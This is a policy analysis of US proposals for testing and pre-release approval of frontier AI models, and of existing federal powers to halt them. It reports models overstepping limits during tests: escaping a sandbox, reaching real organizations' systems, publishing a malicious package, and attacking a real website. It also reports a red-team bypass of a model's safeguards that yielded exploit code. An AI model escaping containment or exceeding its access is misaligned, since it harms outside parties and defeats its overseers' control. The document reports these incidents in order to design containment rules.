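Testing before release can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10 percent chance of catching it, while a million runs by customers would produce about 100 cases. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on the situations most likely to cause the failure, but only if they know which ones those are.

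Congress would therefore do better to name the dangers to test for and the access testers must have, and let officials set the scores in rules they can revise as the tests improve. Whether a bad result blocks the release is a separate decision.

### When the test causes the harm

A test for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, especially when the developer has turned the safeguards off. The Hugging Face attack began in a test inside OpenAI and reached four accounts on four outside services, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The models in that test broke out of their sandbox, but other accidents in 2026 happened because someone had set up the test incorrectly.

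Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests over the summer and found three cases in which models had reached real organizations' systems. Two of the organizations it managed to contact had not noticed the access. One model solved a hacking exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software library, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

OpenAI had a similar accident with Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The testers told the model that it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. A shared testing company can spread a mistake to several developers, which matters for a mandate that would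 send them all to a few licensed evaluators.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, but a federal mandate would mean many more runs, and with more capable models. Less dramatic accidents would add to the total. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

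Any law that requires these tests should set containment rules for them, whether a company or the government runs them:

- Before each series of runs, testers must check that the environment cannot reach the internet. Telling the model that it has no access does not count.
- Fictional targets must use web addresses that nobody can register. The internet's standards bodies already reserve endings such as ".test" for this purpose.
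- A monitoring system outside the model's reach must stop the run if the model contacts anything beyond the test, and a person must be on call to respond.
- Testers must keep logs and a record of how they configured each run, so that anyone who finds a fault months later can trace the other runs it affected.
- If a model reaches a real system, the tester must tell the owner and the government within 72 hours.

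The SC Media commentary supports recording each configuration, because a customer may otherwise be unable to tell whether a fault affected its own test. The rule on internet access needs an exception, since some agents are useful only when they can reach the web. Testers could give these agents a copy of the relevant websites, or allow access to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed.

These accidents should also count as incidents. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would cover only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Excluding tests makes sense when the dangerous behavior stays in the simulation, since finding it is the purpose of the test, but the exclusion should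 end as soon as the model reaches anyone else's system.

### Testing before internal use

A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from the model's earlier use inside the company. By then the developer may have used the model for months to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, often with fewer safeguards than the released version would have. Employees may also have given it access to internal systems that no customer could reach.

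The SAFE AI Act draft would require tests before internal use. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Critics quoted in the article considered this too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

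Internal use is harder to define than release. Developers save many versions of a model during training and try them out as they go, so fully testing each one would halt the work. An engineer asking a half-trained model ten questions poses little risk. The risk rises when the model can run code, use the internet or change the company's own systems without someone approving each action. Giving a model that kind of access would be a better trigger for a full test than internal use alone, and the developer can easily identify it because someone has to grant the access.

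The first test could be short. Cedar might spend a week checking a new model's hacking ability and whether it stays within its instructions, then let a small team use it under close monitoring. A full evaluation, which would also cover weapons, would follow before wider internal use. If a later version did much better on the short test, Cedar would have to repeat the full one. This would slow Cedar's research, and a rival that ignored the rule would gain a few weeks. A week's delay seems reasonable when the model will have access to the systems that train its successor.

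Testing before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the test itself was the first dangerous use. The containment rules therefore have to apply as soon as testers give a model tools, even if every other duty starts later.

### Government or private testers

Each kind of tester lacks something the work requires.

| Tester | Classified knowledge | Capacity | Independence |
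|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes, especially on hacking | Large | Sets the cyber threshold and applies it |
| CAISI | Some, with help from other agencies | $10 million a year | No developer pays it, but staff report informally to the White House |
| Federally funded research centers | Yes | Existing staff and secure buildings | No money from developers, but dependent on government sponsors |
| Private evaluators | Usually little | Small groups | Developers can limit access or drop them |

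Classified knowledge matters most for weapons. A private tester may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct, and the government would not want to explain it. The NSA knows more than any company about how foreign governments break into networks, but it has no special expertise in pathogens. It also breaks into networks itself, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and its staff may prefer to keep a useful flaw secret.

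Private groups can hire more quickly and pay more, and they have done much of the best public work on how agents behave. But AI companies can restrict their access or stop using them, as AP notes. A statutory right of access would fix much of this, and the government could assign and pay these groups, as it could with IVOs. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have developers test their own models and have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department review them regularly. The company that wants to sell a new model would therefore be the first to test it.

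The Federation of American Scientists recommends a compromise for the June order, in which the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. These centers already work with the security agencies and take no money from the developers they would assess. The federation admits that another assessor would add time. If the limit stayed at 30 days, the centers and the NSA would have to work at the same time.

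Some people want the center closer to the White House, which might bring it more attention and money. But officials who have promised not to hold the industry back could then soften a bad result or keep it quiet. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that decisions of such importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group on AI policy, has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI, and it could settle who is in charge of testing before Congress does.

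A civilian office in the Commerce Department is still the best choice to lead testing. It could call on the NSA to help test for hacking risks, the Energy Department for nuclear weapons risks, and private groups for tests that don't require secret information. Congress would have to require the office to publish summaries and give it enough money to test models on time. At $2 million per evaluation, 20 evaluations a year would cost $40 million. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $8 million, or about 0.16 percent of the $5 billion that Cedar spends on AI in an average year.

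## Giving test and audit results legal force

Suppose Cedar, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, plans to release a model on 1 September. On 15 August, testers report that a skilled user can get past the model's biology filter in about a week and obtain useful help with a pathogen. They have seen no sign that anyone is about to try, so an emergency order would be hard to justify. Whether Cedar can still release the model depends on the legal force of the testers' report.

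### From publication to approval

Congress has four main options, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | Who must act | Who bears the cost of delay | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the result | Developer or tester | No release waits; the public bears the risk | The model goes on sale |
| Corrective plan | Developer, by a fixed date | The public bears the risk until the repair | The deadline still binds the developer |
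| Notice and waiting period | Developer gives notice; agency must object in time | Developer and customers, for a limited time | The model goes on sale when the period ends |
| Approval | Developer must persuade the agency | Developer and customers, with no limit unless the law sets one | The model stays off the market |

If Cedar only has to publish the result, it can still release the model on 1 September. It may lose customers because of bad publicity, and insurers may charge it more. But most of the people a pathogen would threaten have never bought anything from Cedar, so they can't punish it by switching to a competitor.

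A corrective plan would give Cedar a deadline for repairing the filter, say 1 November. If Cedar released the model on schedule, the public would be exposed to the faulty filter for two months. This option suits a model already on sale, because withdrawing it would disrupt people who depend on it.

If Cedar had given notice on 2 August and the waiting period were 30 days, the agency would have until 1 September to object. The statute must also define an objection's legal effect. An objection could block the release until Cedar repairs the filter, or only let the agency ask a court to block the release.

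Under an approval requirement, an understaffed office might not decide until December, and Cedar would wait three months even if it had repaired the filter in a week. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model, but hardly anyone notices when a useful one arrives late.

### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the US House of Representatives gives its two kinds of audit very different legal force. Section 4(a) requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a compliance audit that finds a breach of the framework is evidence of a violation. The Attorney General can then seek a fine and a court order.

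An adverse adequacy assessment has no such effect. Cedar only has to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take" on the IVO's recommendations. Nothing in section 5 expressly requires Cedar to take them, to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, or to delay a release in the meantime. Cedar would arguably meet its duty by replying that it intended to do nothing, although the Attorney General could seek a fine for misrepresentation if Cedar promised a repair it never meant to make.

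Two phrases suggest that the drafters wanted more. Section 5(b) mentions "corrective action obligations", and section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only IVOs hold licenses, and the second phrase comes from a list of rules for overseeing them, so a court could decide that it doesn't apply to developers.

The Under Secretary could try to require fixes indirectly, by using the minimum requirements for frameworks to make every developer promise to correct the faults its IVO finds before releasing a model. Section 4(a) would make that promise binding. A developer would probably sue, arguing that Congress wanted companies to explain how they decide on a release and did not authorize the Under Secretary to decide for them. The bill's history would help the developer. *A View from DC*, a column from IAPP,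 an association of privacy professionals, noted that the June draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over release.

The Secretary might also stretch the emergency power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk. On a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present", which would cover Cedar's faulty filter. A court might reject that reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with nothing to do. Congress should close the gap directly, by adding a paragraph like this to section 5(g):

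> The developer shall complete each corrective action by the date stated in its response. If the IVO's opinion is that the response is inadequate, the developer shall not deploy a new or substantially modified model affected by the deficiency until 30 days after the Under Secretary receives the opinion. Within that period, the Under Secretary may order the developer to correct the deficiency before deployment.

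The bill's existing fines for breaches of section 5(g) would apply to the new paragraph. Models already on sale could stay on sale while Cedar made the repair. Cedar could also propose a remedy other than the one the IVO recommended, because the IVO would give an opinion on whether Cedar's response was adequate.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a testing program but not to pass the tests.

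The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, which would include classified tests and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Any developer that trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, or took steps to start such a training run, would have to take part. It would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how it built the system on request. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, even as a free download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

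After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain or reduce the risks. The ban on release depends only on whether the developer took part and supplied what the department asked for, so a developer whose model did terribly could release it the day after receiving the report. The bill's text does not require systems to meet safety criteria before they go to market, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said it did. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is closer to the text. It found no power of regulatory oversight in the bill, but said that the duty to supply information and the penalties made it "a de facto regulatory scheme".

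The bill doesn't say how long a test may take or whether a developer must wait for the result. A release could be delayed for months or not at all, depending on how often the energy secretary asks for more information.

Its start and end dates also need to change. The duty to take part has no separate effective date, so it would bind developers from enactment, even though the program might not exist for another 90 days. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on release has no expiry date. The duty and the ban should both begin when the program opens and end when it closes.

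Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor the use of computing hardware. The department would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing AI that exceeds human abilities at most tasks. In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, welcomes both the plan and the mention of nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law before any approval requirement in the plan could take effect.

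Testing first and choosing the pass mark later makes sense when the tests are new. But Chemical Facility Security News notes that the bill provides no new funding. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action beyond the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse with the current Congress.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI instead. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licensing by an independent body, but their 2025 bill only asks the Energy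 Department to make recommendations about such licensing. Altman also changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

The idea came back in several forms in 2026. Apart from Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the bill closest to an approval requirement is the American AI Security Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it or substantially modifying it. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government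 missed its deadline.

The bill combines a waiting period with something close to approval, because developers must follow the "recommendations" made under it. MeriTalk's description of the reviews covers hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but doesn't mention loss of control.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to license companies as well as models through her National AI Charter Act, which is so far only a framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Under that plan, a deadlocked Congress could leave a large company without permission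 to operate.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the bill would stop the training, modification and release of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would therefore last indefinitely if the government never hired the staff.

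The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have been more cautious. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announces civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and mentions no approval requirement. In it, Representative Celeste Maloy says companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The eventual bill should specify what happens when a company's safety work is inadequate but the danger is not immediate.

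Anthropic's position is also developing. Its draft bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of catastrophe, Baker Botts reports. Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November includes independent testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

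### Mergers, drugs and aircraft

Federal agencies already review mergers, drugs and aircraft before companies can go ahead. The three regimes treat an agency's silence differently.

| Regime | Clock | If the agency is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | 30 days for most deals; longer if the agency asks for more information | The companies can merge |
| Drug approval | 30 days before human trials; usually 6 to 10 months for a decision on sale | Trials can begin, but sales cannot |
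| Aircraft certification | No binding deadline for a decision | The aircraft cannot enter service |

**Mergers.** Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. An agency with concerns can make a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies substantially comply. Only a few percent of deals get one. To stop a merger against the companies' wishes, the government normally has to persuade a judge. Congress chose to review mergers beforehand because merged companies are very hard to separate.

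**Drugs.** A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company must prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, and it must wait for approval even if the FDA misses its target date for a decision.

The rule for sales used to be weaker. Under a 1938 law, a company's application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold. The episode shows the danger of letting applications take effect by default, but also how a determined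 official can extend a short deadline.

**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new design before airlines can use it. An application for a large airliner is valid for five years, after which the manufacturer may have to meet newer safety standards. The FAA leaves much of the checking to authorized employees of the manufacturer. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made some of its flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

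### Rules for software that changes every few weeks

A company that updates its model every three weeks makes about 17 updates a year, and five such companies would make about 85. A 30-day review of one update would still be going on when the next was ready. A workable rule therefore has to separate important changes from routine ones.

Drug and aircraft regulators do this already. A manufacturer needs approval for a major change to a drug, but can often report a minor one in its annual report. For medical devices, Congress went further in 2022 and let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. A manufacturer that stays within the plan doesn't need a new review for each update. Cedar could agree on a similar plan, under which it could fix errors or make the model cheaper to run as long as its scores on a short set of danger tests stayed within set limits. Giving the model new tools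 or much more training would require a new notice. The 737 MAX is a reason to make Cedar repeat the short tests on the final version, no matter who considers the change minor.

The merger regime's short deadline also suits software, because most models would be cleared in 30 days and the agency could concentrate on the few that worried it. Drug trials take years, which is too slow for software, and they test a treatment for a particular condition, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Aircraft standards draw on decades of accident records that AI doesn't have.

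The effect of the agency's silence should depend on how a model is released. Cedar can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, so letting the release go ahead after 30 days is a tolerable risk. But it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so publishing the weights of a model above the compute threshold should require explicit approval, as selling a drug does. This would put more of the burden on developers of open models, so the agency should have a firm deadline that a court could enforce.

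### The arguments over approval

The objection to delay is strongest for models that help defenders, because a hospital can't repair a software flaw with a model it isn't allowed to use. A short deadline would limit the harm, as would giving security teams supervised early access. AI companies can also tolerate some delay. Amodei says Anthropic has postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

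A company that has committed large sums to computing may be less willing to wait. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and cannot cancel most of it. That averages about $1 billion a week. The article concludes that only regulation beforehand will work, because nobody can pay compensation for an existential catastrophe.

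The second objection is that approval protects large firms from new rivals. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse on X, asks whether a new laboratory could meet its obligations before running out of capital. S. 5616, a bill from the previous U.S. Congress, likewise said new requirements should not bar new entrants.

Waiting would usually cost a frontier startup more than the tests would. Alder, the invented company that spends an average of $1 billion a year on AI, would spend about $82 million during a 30-day review, compared with perhaps $2 million for the evaluation. The agency should review applications in the order they arrive, without giving priority to companies it knows well. Startups below the compute threshold would not have to apply.

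**Political favoritism** is harder to deal with. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the Federal Communications Commission approved the merger of Paramount and Skydance only after Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit involving Trump and Skydance had agreed to end its diversity programs. The FTC set a condition about advertisers' political views when it approved two advertising groups' merger. An administration could as easily hold back a model because it disliked the company or the model's answers about politics.

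A waiting period gives officials less room for this, since they cannot block a release by doing nothing. But the FTC obtained its condition even though it reviews mergers under a waiting period. Companies may accept almost any terms to avoid a long fight. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge would help, and the statute should forbid conditions unrelated to catastrophic risk. Conversely, an administration that opposes regulation could let every waiting period run out. Congress could require a published evaluation for each model, which would at least make the neglect visible.

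Some opponents fear losing ground to foreign competitors. AP reports that Trump sees the industry as critical for global competition. Amodei opposes a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But a rule about release hurts a company's sales more than it slows its research, since the company can keep training its next model while it waits. The objection would be much stronger if Congress also required approval before training or internal use.

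The most serious difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework because its risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. That is a strong argument against a general approval requirement now, but a weaker one against a waiting period, because an agency only has to identify a particular fault to object, such as Cedar's filter, but has to be confident that no serious faults remain to approve. Congress could start with the waiting period and require approval for a particular danger once testers can measure it reliably.

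## What existing law lets the government stop

A waiting period or an approval requirement would need a new statute. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic take two frontier models off the market, although Congress did not design those controls for that purpose.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was meant for defending computer systems.

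Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this, and senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. According to Lau and colleagues, Dario Amodei refused because he thought a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing them.

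Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

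The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The regulation Lutnick cited addresses a different concern, foreign military intelligence.

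**Why Americans lost access.** The letter did not restrict US citizens or permanent residents, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the letter took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If Anthropic had let 10,000 foreign nationals use the models and the government had counted one violation for each, the maximum would have been at least $3 billion.

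The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the government has not published any that contradict them.

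After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

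No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a California software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case soon after the controls ended, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licenses to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence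 service.

Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians. The act has a process for identifying emerging technologies, with review by several agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether the department had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

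The harder legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control:

- **The weights** are the easiest to treat as technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
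- **The model's answers** might count if they contained information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model** is what the letter restricted, and it is the least likely of the three to count as an export.

The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

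The government's best reply is that a foreign company with access to a model could copy much of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model an export.

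Even on the government's broadest reading, these controls apply only when a foreign country or a foreign person is involved. The license requirement covers "in-country" transfers, which the regulations define as transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could require a license before a foreign engineer worked on a model in California, but it could not use the act to stop the engineer's American colleagues. Losing the foreign staff might still slow a training run.

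Court review is limited too. The act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency, so a challenger has to argue that an order is unconstitutional or that the agency had no legal power to make it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes Legion as making the second argument.

### Emergency economic powers

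The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. For example, he could forbid an American developer from serving customers in Russia, and the government would not have to show that the developer had "released" any technology. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

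However, the act does not let the president restrict the import or export of informational materials, such as publications, films and artworks. Legion argued that this exemption also protects Fable and its answers. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. But the government could reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover a model's answers. TikTok's users were sharing existing videos, while a model writes each answer on request, and Treasury's sanctions rules have long treated material made to order differently from material that already exists.

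In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this does not include taxing them. The ruling left in place the power to block transactions, so it does not prevent the president from cutting off a foreign customer's access to a model. But if an administration read a new power into the act's general wording, such as a power to stop an American company from training a model, the courts could reject that too.

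The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be hard to apply to training inside the United States, because the threat must come largely from abroad and a foreign party must have an interest in the property. The government might argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in a company's models, but a court would have good reason to reject that theory, since it would let the government control almost any large American company. Companies can use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency's orders under IEEPA, though judges rarely question the president's declaration of an emergency.

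### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a way to get things made. It lets the president require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, then decided not to, according to Lau and Frame (2026), in *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. He wanted the company to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, not to stop developing them.

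But the act could stop training indirectly. Suppose a company called Cedar is training a model on 100,000 chips. If the government gave a defense project first claim on all of them, Cedar would have to stop, even if everyone involved was American. The government would need a real use for the computing, because a judge could well find that leaving the chips idle did nothing for national defense. Cedar might also rent chips elsewhere and keep training. To control the general civilian market for computing, the president would have to find that computing was scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise secure it without seriously disrupting that market.

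The act also lets the government demand information. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that power to require reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could learn about a dangerous training run from such reports, but the reports would not give them the power to stop it.

A company can ask a court whether an order goes beyond the act, but the act exempts its regulations from most ordinary rulemaking procedures. Most of the act's powers are also temporary, so a regime that relied on them would depend on Congress renewing them.

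### Foreign technology in supply chains

Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in 2019 under IEEPA, and the Commerce Department's rules under it let the department ban transactions involving information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or directs. The department must find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used the rules to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

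The department could use the same power against a Chinese developer's app. It might also be able to stop an American startup from building a product on a Chinese model, although it would have trouble keeping people from downloading free weights. The rules do not apply if the model and its suppliers are American. Affected companies normally get a chance to respond before a final decision and can challenge it in court.

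### Procurement bans and the Pentagon dispute

The government can also refuse to buy a company's models, or keep federal contractors from using them. Before February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful military purpose, but Anthropic's policy prohibited using it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

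On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Lau and Frame report that the government had never before publicly given an American company that label. Parloff (2026) notes in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that one of the laws involved was section 3252 of title 10. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases because an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the company's terms of sale.

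The case led to two lines of litigation. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures and then ruled for Anthropic in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she had earlier said the government's position seemed at odds with the First Amendment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

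The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled more favorably for the government in a narrower case about a different rule. In April it declined to suspend the designation, and a divided panel later allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

Losing the Pentagon contract could not have stopped Anthropic from developing models, because the contract was a small part of its $14 billion in annualized revenue. The ban on contractors was a far greater threat. As the California court describes it, defense contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, a defense contractor, supplies much of the computing Anthropic needs. If the ban had survived and Amazon had followed it strictly, Anthropic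 could have lost computing it needed for training. A purchasing rule would then have had the effect of a halt order against an American company, without any finding that a model was dangerous.

### The Federal Trade Commission Act

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and, unlike the trade powers, applies even when no other country is involved. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

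The FTC could, for example, act against a developer that sold a model as having safeguards it lacked. It can order a company to stop a practice, or ask a judge for an injunction when it cannot wait for its own proceedings to finish. Its remedies can include deletion of the model itself. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built with users' photos.

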